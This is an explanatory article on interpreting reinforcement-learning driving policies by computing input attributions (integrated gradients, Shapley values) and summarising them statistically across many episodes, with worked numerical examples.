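# Explaining reinforcement learning driving policies by testing input attributions statistically over many episodes

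## Driving policies and the question of what they respond to

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error, using a numerical score for how well its actions turn out. Engineers use it to train programs that drive simulated cars. At each step, the program steers or changes speed, a simulator computes what happens next, and the score goes up or down. After millions of steps, the program may drive quite well. But the trained program is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands of learned numbers, and nobody specified which cars it should watch or when it should brake.

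One way to find out what the network responds to is to divide the credit for each decision among its inputs, then check statistically whether a pattern holds over many drives.

### A highway agent

Farama Foundation's *Highway* documents a small open simulator that is a convenient example. By default, the simulator puts fifty vehicles on a four-lane road. The *agent*, the program that makes the decisions, controls one additional car and decides once a second. Everything else, including the road and traffic, is the *environment*.

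Before each decision the agent receives an *observation*. Farama Foundation's *Observations* describes the default layout as a table with the agent's own car in the first row and four nearby vehicles below it. Each row holds five numbers: whether a vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in those two directions. Each of the 25 numbers is an *input feature*. The simulator scales them to a small range and can express the other cars' values relative to the agent's own. If 100 metres and 20 metres per second both count as 1, a car 20 metres ahead in the same lane and 5 metres per second slower appears as a distance of 0.20, a sideways offset of 0 and a relative speed of −0.25. Spare rows contain only zeros, so a distance of zero can mean either that a vehicle is beside the agent's car or that the row is empty. Only the first number in the row distinguishes these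 cases.

The observation captures only part of the situation. Murphy's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the state of the environment from the partial and possibly noisy view of it that the agent receives. For example, whether the driver in the next lane is about to pull out is part of the state, but the table above has no column for it.

After each action comes a *reward*, a single number. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* gives the usual form as a speed term minus a collision term:

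$$R = a\,\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} - b \cdot \text{collision}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, "collision" is 1 if it has crashed and 0 otherwise, and $a$ and $b$ set the weight of each term. The highway task gives up to 0.4 for speed (nothing at 20 metres per second, the full amount at 30), adds 0.1 for driving in the right-most lane and subtracts 1 for a collision. At 25 metres per second in the right-most lane, the agent receives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3. The simulator then rescales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, because an agent that kept losing points might learn to crash early to stop the losses.

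That reward does not include the distance to the car ahead. The foundation left it out on purpose, expecting agents to learn a safe following distance in training because the car in front could brake at any time and an agent that follows too closely will sometimes hit it. That may happen, but nobody can tell from the reward whether a particular trained agent uses the gap, or whether it uses it as a careful driver would.

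What training tries to maximise is not the next reward but the *return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's rule of thumb is that $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ corresponds to looking about $T$ steps ahead, so for an agent that decides once a second, 0.95 means roughly twenty seconds. Looking ahead lets an agent learn to brake in a task that rewards speed, because it gives up a little reward now to avoid a large loss some seconds later.

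An *episode* is one complete drive. In the highway task, it ends with a collision or after 40 seconds, so it contains at most 40 decisions, and the next episode begins with new traffic. Other set-ups use different episode lengths and decision rates. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, study agents that set acceleration and steering ten times a second for up to eight seconds, in scenes taken from recorded traffic. Their three agents have the same network design and training data but different rewards. The first reward only penalises collisions, driving off the road and running red lights. The second adds an incentive to make progress along the route, and the third also covers comfort, speeding and the time left before a possible collision.

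The *policy* is the trained function that takes in an observation and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. The question "What does the agent respond to?" is about this function.

### Choosing a manoeuvre or setting an acceleration

Farama Foundation's *Actions* describes two kinds of output that the same simulator allows. In the default version, the agent picks one of five manoeuvres: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, go faster, go slower, or carry on. Simple controllers then work the pedals and the wheel. This kind of policy typically produces five probabilities that sum to one. In the continuous version, the agent sets the acceleration directly, from −5 to 5 metres per second squared, and also the steering angle if the user wants it. This kind of policy often produces the centre and width of a bell curve, and the agent draws the value it sends to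 the simulator from that curve. Some systems use two agents, one that picks the manoeuvre and one that sets the acceleration while the car keeps its lane.

This difference affects how the driving can be explained. With manoeuvres, one has to say which probability needs explaining, and anything that raises the probability of "slower" must lower that of another manoeuvre. A probability can also change a lot without affecting the driving. If the agent always takes its most probable manoeuvre, it still chooses "slower" when that probability drops from 0.80 to 0.60. With accelerations there is only one number to explain, but someone has to decide where braking starts, because easing off at −0.2 and an emergency stop at −5 are both negative accelerations.

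### Crediting one decision to its inputs

Suppose the agent comes up behind a slower car and the policy gives "slower" a probability of 0.80. (The numbers in this example, here and later, are invented.) On an empty road, with the agent's own car at its usual speed, the same policy would give "slower" a probability of 0.10. Attributing the decision to its inputs means dividing the difference of 0.70 among them: perhaps 0.50 to the distance to the car ahead, 0.25 to its relative speed, and −0.05 to the agent's own speed, which slightly lowered the probability of "slower". Each share is an *attribution*, and the empty road is the *baseline*, the situation used for comparison. Several formulas can divide the difference, and they do not always give the same shares.

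An input attribution gives a fairly definite meaning to a statement such as "the agent braked because of the car ahead", but that statement applies only to one second of one drive.

Researchers on explainable reinforcement learning call this a local explanation. *TREX* (2026), a method for explaining agents with several objectives, distinguishes local techniques, which explain specific decisions, from global ones, which explain an agent's overall behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) similarly sorts more than 250 papers by whether their methods explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy.

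Local explanations are useful for investigating individual failures. *STACHE* (2025), which explains single decisions, gives the example of a taxi agent that generally performs well but then turns into a wall. An investigator wants to know why the agent made that turn, and an average over ten thousand uneventful turns would not explain it.

A single explained decision is weak evidence about the agent. An input's influence on a policy can vary with the situation. The gap to the car ahead may dominate the decision at 20 metres and have no effect at 80, or it may matter only when the left lane is full and the agent cannot overtake. Two policies can also make the same decision with the same attributions, yet differ in nearly every other situation. For example, one may brake whenever the gap closes, while the other brakes mostly when its own speed is high and happened to be close to another car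 in the decision being explained. People also tend to pick decisions that look interesting, which is a poor way to find typical ones.

The claim that the agent usually brakes because of the car ahead is ambiguous. It could mean that the car ahead contributes heavily to most of the agent's braking decisions, or that the agent brakes most of the time when a slow car is close ahead. An agent that rarely brakes, and then only for cars ahead, fits the first meaning but may fall far short of the second. Averaging attributions over braking decisions tests only the first meaning. Testing the second requires examining every occasion on which a slow car was close ahead, including those on which the agent did nothing.

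### The statistical terms

A *sample* is a set of cases collected to stand in for a larger set. If an analyst runs 100 separate drives and picks one braking decision at random from each, those 100 decisions are the sample. The larger set is all the braking decisions the agent would make in that kind of traffic.

The *mean* is the ordinary average. Suppose the credit to the gap averages 0.10 over the 100 decisions, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of single values from the mean) of 0.40. If the values follow a bell curve, the credit is negative in about two brakings out of five, meaning that the gap counted against braking, which the mean alone does not show.

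A *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a test is meant to challenge, usually that some effect is exactly zero. For the braking agent, it could be that the gap's average credit is zero over all the braking the agent would ever do in such traffic, and that the 0.10 is due to chance in which 100 decisions were sampled.

The *p-value* measures how well the data fit that assumption. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test result at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. In the example it is about 0.014, which is below the customary cut-off of 0.05, so the result is called "statistically significant".

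A p-value of 0.014 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1.4 per cent chance of being true, though this is a very common misreading. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read such results and found misreadings in every group, including people who teach statistics. A small p-value can also occur because another assumption is false, such as the assumption that the decisions are independent of one another. It also doesn't show that an effect is large. With 10,000 drives instead of 100 and the same spread, a mean credit of just 0.01 would give nearly the same p-value, about 0.012. Simulation makes samples of that size easy to collect, and Greenland and colleagues warn that very minor effects can then pass the test.

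A *confidence interval* is more informative because it gives a range of sizes. The 95 per cent interval in the example runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, so on average the gap might add almost nothing to the probability of braking, or nearly a fifth. The 95 per cent means that if the analyst repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh drives, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true mean, provided that the assumptions hold.

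*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities change together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's version measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Spearman's version replaces each value with its rank (smallest, second smallest and so on) before doing the same calculation. It therefore measures whether one quantity consistently rises or falls as the other rises, even if the relation isn't a straight line.

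Suppose the agent brakes at 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 and 0.31 metres per second squared when the gap is 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 metres. Braking gets gentler as the gap grows, so Spearman's correlation is −1. Pearson's is only about −0.75 because the relation is curved. Pearson's correlation is also sensitive to outliers, so one unusual emergency stop can shift it noticeably. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical paper on choosing between correlation measures, notes this sensitivity. Both correlations can miss a relation that rises and then falls.

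### Three questions in one

"Does this agent usually brake because of the car ahead?" now turns into three questions, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. Which inputs receive credit when the agent brakes? This is a matter of calculation, though the answer depends on the formula and on the baseline.
2. Is the pattern more than chance? In other words, would a fresh batch of drives show it again, or did it come from the particular drives in the sample?
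3. Does the pattern show how the agent behaves in general? That would require the agent to brake less if the gap were longer and everything else stayed the same, and to do so across the range of traffic it meets.

The answer to the first two questions can be a firm yes even when the answer to the third is no. Suppose all 100 drives took place in dense traffic, where there is nearly always a car close in front. The gap to that car might then receive most of the credit almost every time the agent brakes, with a tiny p-value. On an emptier road, the same agent might brake mostly for cars that cut in from the side.

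## How credit for a single decision is divided among the inputs

Credit for a decision would be easy to divide if the policy were a weighted sum of its inputs, because each input's share would be its weight times its distance from the baseline value. In a neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others, so each input's contribution is much less obvious.

Suppose a hypothetical policy's braking strength equals closing speed times proximity, with both inputs ranging from 0 to 1. Closing speed is 0 when the car ahead is getting no nearer. Proximity is 0 when that car is far away and 1 when the bumpers almost touch. At a closing speed of 0.8 and a proximity of 0.5, the policy brakes at 0.4. If either input were 0, it would not brake. One could therefore credit each input with the whole 0.4, but the credits would then add up to 0.8, twice the actual braking.

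Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are two widely used ways to settle the division.

### Integrated gradients

The *gradient* with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes slightly. It fails as a measure of credit when the output has levelled off. Suppose an agent brakes harder as the gap to the car ahead closes, until the brakes are fully on. Moving slightly closer then doesn't change the braking, so the gradient is zero, even though the small gap is the reason the agent is braking.

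Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the actual input. Write $f$ for the policy's output, $x$ for the actual input and $x'$ for the baseline. The credit for input $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

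As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is how far the input moved.

In the braking example, suppose both inputs are 0 at the baseline. The gradient with respect to closing speed is the proximity, which rises from 0 to 0.5 along the line and averages 0.25. Closing speed changes by 0.8, so its credit is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The gradient with respect to proximity is the closing speed, which averages 0.4, so the credit for proximity is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

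The two credits add up to 0.4, which is the output minus the baseline output. This property, called *completeness*, holds for integrated gradients in general. On each tiny stretch of the line, the change in output is the sum of the changes caused by each input's movement, and adding up all the stretches gives the total change. Completeness is a fairly weak guarantee, however, because giving all 0.4 to closing speed would also satisfy it.

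An input that the policy never uses gets exactly zero credit, because the gradient of the output with respect to that input is zero everywhere. Each input gets the same credit in any two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal calculations differ, because the formula depends only on how outputs respond to inputs.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness provides a check, since the total credit in the braking example should be 0.4. With 20 points, Sundararajan and colleagues' version of the sum gives each input 0.21, so the total of 0.42 is 5 per cent too high. With 300 points, the total is 0.401. If the total is too far off, one adds points.

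### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two of them can pass a law and none can do so alone, so each party, including the one with 2 seats, gets a third of the credit.

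For a policy, the players are the inputs. Start with every input hidden, reveal them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes each time. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the policy's output when only the inputs in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before input $i$.

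The simplest way to hide an input is to set it to its baseline value. With baseline (0, 0), revealing closing speed first changes nothing because proximity is still 0. Revealing proximity then adds 0.4. In the opposite order, revealing closing speed adds the 0.4. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 0.2, the same as with integrated gradients.

Shapley values also satisfy completeness. In addition, two inputs with identical effects get equal credit, an input that never changes $v$ gets zero, and the credits for a weighted mixture of two policies are the same mixture of the two policies' credits. No other formula has all four properties. But the proof is for a given $v$, and $v$ depends on how hiding an input is defined.

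*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several existing attribution methods into this framework under the name SHAP. The paper's term *SHAP value* now commonly means a Shapley value, usually approximate, for a model's input.

Approximation is necessary because the number of subsets doubles with every input. An exact calculation for one decision by the highway agent would need all of the roughly 33.5 million subsets of its 25 inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 inputs. A common approximation is to average over a random sample of orders. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving it takes four times as many. Sampling works with any policy that one can run, whereas integrated gradients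 needs access to the network's gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, give an example in which the two formulas disagree because the output is the smaller of two inputs. This could describe a car that drives at the lower of the speeds allowed by the road sign and by the gap. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because it is the smaller of the two all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, because raising either one alone from zero leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right. There are also proofs that no attribution method can meet every reasonable requirement at once.

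### The baseline is part of the question

With the same braking policy and input, the baseline could instead be (0.4, 0), which represents a distant car that the agent is already approaching at a moderate speed. The baseline output is still zero, so there is still 0.4 to divide.

With integrated gradients, closing speed now moves by only 0.4 and its gradient still averages 0.25, so it gets 0.1. Proximity moves by 0.5 and its gradient averages 0.6, so it gets 0.3. The Shapley calculation gives the same answer. Revealing proximity first adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and revealing closing speed then adds another 0.2. Revealing closing speed first adds nothing, and revealing proximity then adds 0.4. Averaged over the two orders, closing speed gets 0.1 and proximity gets 0.3.

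| Baseline (closing speed, proximity) | Credit to closing speed | Credit to proximity |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.4 |

In the last row, closing speed gets no credit because its value is the same in the baseline as in the actual input, although the policy uses it just as much as before. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar product and conclude that both answers are valid because they address different questions. The first row explains why the agent brakes now when it would not if no car were closing in, and the last explains why it brakes now when it would not for a car approaching equally fast from far away.

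Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black picture for an image classifier. Driving has no obvious equivalent. Filling the highway table with zeros would represent an empty road, but it would also set the agent's own speed to zero, and a stationary car on an empty motorway is not a neutral input. The straight line from the baseline to the actual input can also pass through unrealistic states, such as a vehicle that is half present between "no vehicle" and "vehicle 20 metres ahead". The network produces some output for that input, but nothing in training made the output sensible.

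Instead of a single baseline, one can use a set of ordinary observations and average the credits over all of them. *Expected gradients* does this for integrated gradients. For Shapley values, Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that hiding inputs by drawing replacements from such a set gives exactly the average of the credits computed against each member separately. (This holds if the draw ignores the values of the inputs that stay visible.)

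They argue that the comparison set should fit the question. When they compared a rejected loan application with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio got almost no credit for the rejection. All three got noticeably more when the comparison was only with accepted applications. An analyst who wants to know why a car braked could compare that decision with moments when the car kept its speed, rather than with all moments on the road.

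Averaging an input's credit over baselines can hide large positive and negative credits that cancel out. In a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour, Merrick and Taly found that the time of day got an average credit of only about 3 rentals. Yet in more than 60 per cent of the separate comparisons it had the largest credit of any input, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The same could easily happen with a car's own speed, which may count towards braking when compared with slow moments and against it when compared with fast ones.

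The average is also uncertain if the set of baselines is small. With 100 randomly chosen baselines, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the attribution to the time of day ran from −36 to 15 rentals. This uncertainty is in the explanation of a single prediction and is separate from the variation between decisions, so collecting more decisions does not make any single attribution more accurate.

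### Two ways to hide an input

When the baseline is a set of observations, there are two ways to fill in a hidden input. *Marginal* hiding draws the replacement independently of the inputs that remain visible. *Conditional* hiding draws it only from situations that match the visible inputs. With $X$ standing for a randomly drawn observation, the two definitions are

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

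where $\bar S$ is the set of hidden inputs and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. Suppose the visible input is a gap of 10 metres and the agent's own speed is hidden. Marginal hiding tries speeds from the whole drive, including 30 metres per second. Conditional hiding tries only speeds that occurred with gaps of 10 metres, which may all have been low.

The two agree when the inputs are independent of one another. In traffic they rarely are.

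Conditional hiding breaks the rule that an unused input gets zero credit. Merrick and Taly show this with an imaginary removal company whose hiring system accepts every man and rejects everyone else, regardless of how well they lift. In the example's data, all the good lifters are men, so anyone who lifts well is certain to be accepted. When the system accepts a man who lifts well, conditional hiding gives sex and lifting ability a credit of 0.05 each, while marginal hiding gives sex 0.10 and lifting ability 0.

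Beechey and colleagues make a related point with a self-driving car at a junction, where a road sign shows an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles. They imagine two agents that both always turn right at this sign. Agent A follows the arrow, and turns at random if it cannot see the arrow. Agent B turns right if it sees either the arrow or the 10-mile distance, and turns at random if it sees neither.

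| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right, both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Only the arrow visible | 1 | 1 |
| Only the distance visible | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credit to the arrow | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credit to the distance | 0 | 0.25 |

These agents act identically when the whole sign is visible. Their inputs receive different credit only because the agents would act differently if part of the sign were hidden. A real policy has no built-in behaviour for missing inputs, so the analyst has to define it by choosing how to hide them.

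The choice between conditional and marginal hiding affects the credit even on a route with two signs. Suppose the car passes "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles", and always obeys the arrow. Under conditional hiding, the distance alone identifies the sign and therefore the turn, and Beechey and colleagues calculate a credit of 0.25 for each input. That result depends only on how the policy acts at the two real signs, so it would be the same for a policy that never reads the distance. Marginal hiding would give such a policy 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance, correctly showing that it uses only the arrow. However, marginal hiding requires showing the policy a sign reading "left, 10 miles", which does not exist on the route.

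The main objection to marginal hiding is that it can feed a policy impossible traffic, and the policy's response to such traffic may mean very little. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional hiding for this reason. They add that marginal hiding's guarantee of zero credit for unused inputs matters less than it seems, since neural networks tend to use every input at least slightly. Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running disagreement on this point among statisticians and computer scientists.

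Marginal hiding is better suited to measuring how much the policy relies on an input, because it changes that input without adjusting the visible ones to match. Conditional hiding measures how much an input reveals about what the agent will do, and an input can reveal a great deal without affecting the policy.

### An early driving case

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) applies SHAP to an agent that drives alone on a single-lane road with changing speed limits. The agent receives seven inputs: its speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. It outputs one number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). The reward penalises deviating from the speed limit, energy use, jerky driving and speeding.

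They explained one moment in detail, 270 metres into a test drive. The car was travelling at 21.7 metres per second, and the limit had just risen to 33.3. The agent chose full acceleration. The calculation starts from a *base rate* of 0.08, the output when every input is unknown, and then adds the credits:

| Contribution | Value |
|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.08 |
| Current speed | −0.78 |
| Previous acceleration | +0.09 |
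| Current speed limit | +1.45 |
| The other four inputs together | +0.16 |
| Output | 1.0 |

Liessner and colleagues conclude that the agent accelerated mainly because of the high limit, which is a reasonable reading. The large negative credit for speed means that the car's speed held the acceleration back compared with the rest of the drive, not that the agent was inclined to slow down. An attribution method can credit a difference between two inputs only by splitting the credit between them, so the two large numbers with opposite signs may well reflect the single fact that the car was 11.6 metres per second below the limit.

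Liessner and colleagues also coloured each input's curve over the whole drive by its credit. The distance to the next speed limit, for example, had a braking effect shortly before a lower limit began. The distance to the limit after that got almost no credit anywhere, and they infer that it seems less important to the agent. The inference is weak because that distance stayed at its maximum of 150 metres throughout the drive, and the comparison data came from the same drive. The input therefore always equalled its baseline value and would have got zero credit however strongly the policy responded to it.

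### How much background data is enough

Liessner and colleagues used a fast approximation designed for neural networks. A more general one, KernelSHAP, works with any policy. It picks random subsets of inputs to keep and replaces the others with values from a set of observations called the *background data*. It records the policy's output each time and then fits a simple additive formula to the results:

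$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ kept its real value and 0 if it was replaced. The fit gives most weight to subsets that keep very few or nearly all of the inputs, and the fitted numbers $\phi_i$ are the estimated SHAP values.

More background data gives steadier estimates but takes longer. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on six simulated control tasks, one with a moon lander and five with swimming, hopping or walking robots. The agents had 8 to 27 inputs and controlled 2 to 8 motors or engines. For each task, the researchers recorded ten episodes and reduced the data to between 1 and 100 background samples, either by picking observations at random or by clustering similar observations and using the cluster centres. They then computed SHAP values for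 1,000 decisions and compared them with values based on 1,000 background samples.

With random picking, the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected from averaging. Clustering gave smaller errors. On the moon lander, the error with 20 samples, estimated from fitted curves, was about 0.11 standard deviations of the agent's actions for random picking and 0.045 for clustering. On the four-legged robot with 27 inputs, the figures were about 0.06 and 0.03. Clustering took seconds or tens of seconds, while the SHAP calculations could take hours, so it added very little to the total running time.

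Engelhardt and colleagues judged that as few as five background samples were enough, because the error was then well below the typical spread of the SHAP values. That standard suits large credits better than small ones, because an error that hardly matters for a credit of 0.5 can reverse the sign of a credit of 0.02.

The experiment shows how quickly the estimates stabilise as background data grows, but not whether they are correct, because the reference values came from the same ten episodes and the same way of hiding inputs. A second experiment in the paper, in which agents had to act without one of their inputs, comes closer to testing correctness. None of the six tasks involved driving. In traffic, cluster centres may cause another problem, because averaging a scene with a car in the next lane and a scene without one produces a scene that never occurs.

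### Choosing the output to explain

All these formulas explain a single number. For an agent that picks manoeuvres, the obvious choice is the probability of the manoeuvre it took. The network usually computes a *score* for each manoeuvre first and then turns the scores $s_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Explaining a manoeuvre's score can give a very different result from explaining its probability. Suppose "slower" has a score of 1, "change left" has a score of 0, and the other manoeuvres are unlikely enough to ignore. The probability of "slower" is then 0.73. If the left lane clears and this raises the score of "change left" to 2 without changing the score of "slower", the probability of "slower" drops to 0.27. With the earlier situation as the baseline, the free lane gets a credit of −0.46 for the probability of "slower" and 0 for its score.

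Probabilities are closer than scores to what the car does, but they barely change near 0 or 1, so an input that makes a nearly certain decision even more certain gets almost no credit. Scores do not flatten out, but a single score is meaningless by itself, because an input that raised every score by 2 would get a credit of 2 for "slower" without affecting the driving. The difference between two scores avoids that problem and suits questions such as why the agent braked when it could have overtaken.

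The probabilities of the manoeuvres always add up to 1, so an input's credits across all manoeuvres add up to 0 if the baseline is the same for each. At the junction, for example, Agent A's arrow gets 0.5 for turning right and −0.5 for turning left.

When an agent draws its acceleration from a bell curve, Beechey and colleagues explain only the curve's mean, not its width. If heavy rain made the acceleration more erratic without changing its average, the rain would get no credit. They also derive Shapley values for the expected return, which explain the agent's performance rather than its choice of action.

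### Why an attention weight is not an attribution

Some driving networks contain numbers that look like ready-made attributions. The agents that Benabdelouahad and colleagues study receive 280 *tokens*, each a small bundle of numbers describing one element of the scene, such as a nearby vehicle at one moment or a point on the road. An attention layer combines the tokens. It compares a learned vector $q$, the query, with a vector $k_j$ computed from each token, and turns the results into weights:

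$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{280} e^{\,q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, which is 16 in these agents. The layer then computes a third vector from each token, multiplies it by the token's weight and adds up the results. These networks have 16 queries, each with several sets of weights, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues average these weights to get one *attention weight* per token.

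Attention weights are never negative and always add up to 1, whereas attributions can be positive or negative and add up to a difference between two outputs. An attention weight is not tied to a baseline or a particular output, so the same weight applies to both the steering and the acceleration. It also doesn't reflect the size or content of the vector it multiplies. A token with a weight of 0.3 can contribute nothing, because its vector is close to zero or because later layers don't use it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that in some networks information also reaches the output by routes that bypass attention.

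In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the attention weights of text-processing networks with gradients and with the effect of deleting one word at a time. They also shuffled the weights and searched for very different weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that the attention weights did not consistently correlate with the gradients or the deletion effects, and that many alternative sets of weights produced similar outputs.

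Those networks were not driving policies, and Wiegreffe and Pinter later found that attention weights can be informative if researchers validate them properly. Without addressing that dispute, Benabdelouahad and colleagues use attention weights to find out whether a different reward changes which parts of the scene the network weights most heavily. The weights do not need to explain any particular decision for that purpose.

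## Summarising attributions over many decisions

An attribution method applied to a long drive produces a table with one row per decision and one column per input feature. For the highway agent, an hour at one decision per second gives 3,600 rows and 25 columns, or 90,000 attributions. These are too many to read individually, so analysts reduce each column to one or two statistics, and the choice of statistic can determine which input ranks highest.

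### Statistics for a single input

Write $\phi_{t,i}$ for the credit to input $i$ at decision $t$, and $N$ for the number of decisions. The signed mean $m_i$, the mean absolute value $M_i$ and the standard deviation $s_i$ are

$$m_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \phi_{t,i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} |\phi_{t,i}|, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (\phi_{t,i} - m_i)^2}$$

A fourth statistic is the share of decisions in which the credit exceeds some threshold in size. Suppose three inputs get the following credits for the probability of "slower", compared with one fixed moment in ordinary traffic:

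| Input | Credits | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation | Share above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the car ahead | +0.3 in half the decisions, −0.3 in the other half | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Own speed | +0.1 in every decision | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Neighbour's sideways speed | +0.8 in one decision out of ten, otherwise 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 10% |

The signed mean shows whether, on average, an input pushed the agent towards braking or away from it. The gap shifted the probability of braking by 0.3 in every decision, but it ranks last by this measure because short gaps raised the probability as much as long gaps lowered it. An analyst who looked only at signed means might wrongly conclude that the gap has no influence.

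Some cancellation is certain when the baseline is the whole set of decisions in the table, which is a common set-up. By completeness, the attributions in each row add up to that decision's output minus the average output. These differences average to zero over the table, so the signed mean attributions of all the inputs add up to zero. If the policy is a weighted sum of its inputs, each input's signed mean is zero, however large its weight.

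The mean absolute value measures how far an input typically moves the output in either direction. It is a common definition of "feature importance", and it ranks the gap first. However, it also counts estimation error as credit. If an input's true credit is always zero but the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean absolute value is about 0.04, so testing whether it is above zero is pointless.

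The standard deviation measures how much an input's attribution varies across decisions. It is zero for the vehicle's own speed, which had the same small attribution in every decision. When the standard deviation is much larger than the mean, as it is for the neighbouring vehicle's sideways speed, the mean may not resemble the attribution in any actual decision.

The share of decisions in which an input's attribution exceeds a threshold measures how often that input matters. The neighbour's sideways speed has a slightly lower mean absolute attribution than own speed, but it dominated one decision in ten, presumably when a car was cutting in. The threshold is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the share for own speed from 0 to 100 per cent, so reporting several thresholds is safer.

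Correlating an input's credit with its value shows which values favour braking, which none of the statistics above can show. If the gap gets a credit of +0.3 at 10 metres and −0.3 at 60 metres, the correlation is −1, meaning that shorter gaps favour braking, even though the signed mean is zero. The correlation does not measure the size of the credits, because +0.001 and −0.001 at the same distances would also give −1. *Attributation Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Based Highway Driver* (2022) links attributions to input values over a very large set of decisions and analyses the results statistically.

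For an agent that picks manoeuvres, the analyst also has to decide whether to summarise each manoeuvre separately. Suppose the analyst explains only the manoeuvre the agent chose, and the gap's attribution is +0.3 both when a short gap favours "slower" and when a long gap favours "faster". The pooled mean of +0.3 shows that the gap supported the agent's choices, but not that it supported opposite choices at different distances. Separate summaries for "slower" and "faster" show this, but they still leave out the times when the agent should have braked and didn't.

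### Combining several actions

If the agent sets both acceleration and steering, each input has one mean absolute value per action, in different units. Engelhardt and colleagues combine them by dividing each by the standard deviation $\sigma_a$ of that action and then averaging over the $A$ actions:

$$\mathrm{FI}_i = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} \frac{M_{i,a}}{\sigma_a}$$

Suppose acceleration has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres per second squared, and steering angle has one of 0.02 radians. The gap has a mean absolute credit of 0.6 for acceleration and 0.001 for steering. Dividing each credit by the standard deviation of its action gives 0.4 and 0.05, so the gap's importance is their average, 0.225. The car's position in its lane has credits of 0.075 and 0.012, which become 0.05 and 0.6, so its importance is 0.325. Without dividing by the standard deviations, the gap would seem about seven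 times as important as lane position, because accelerations are larger numbers than steering angles.

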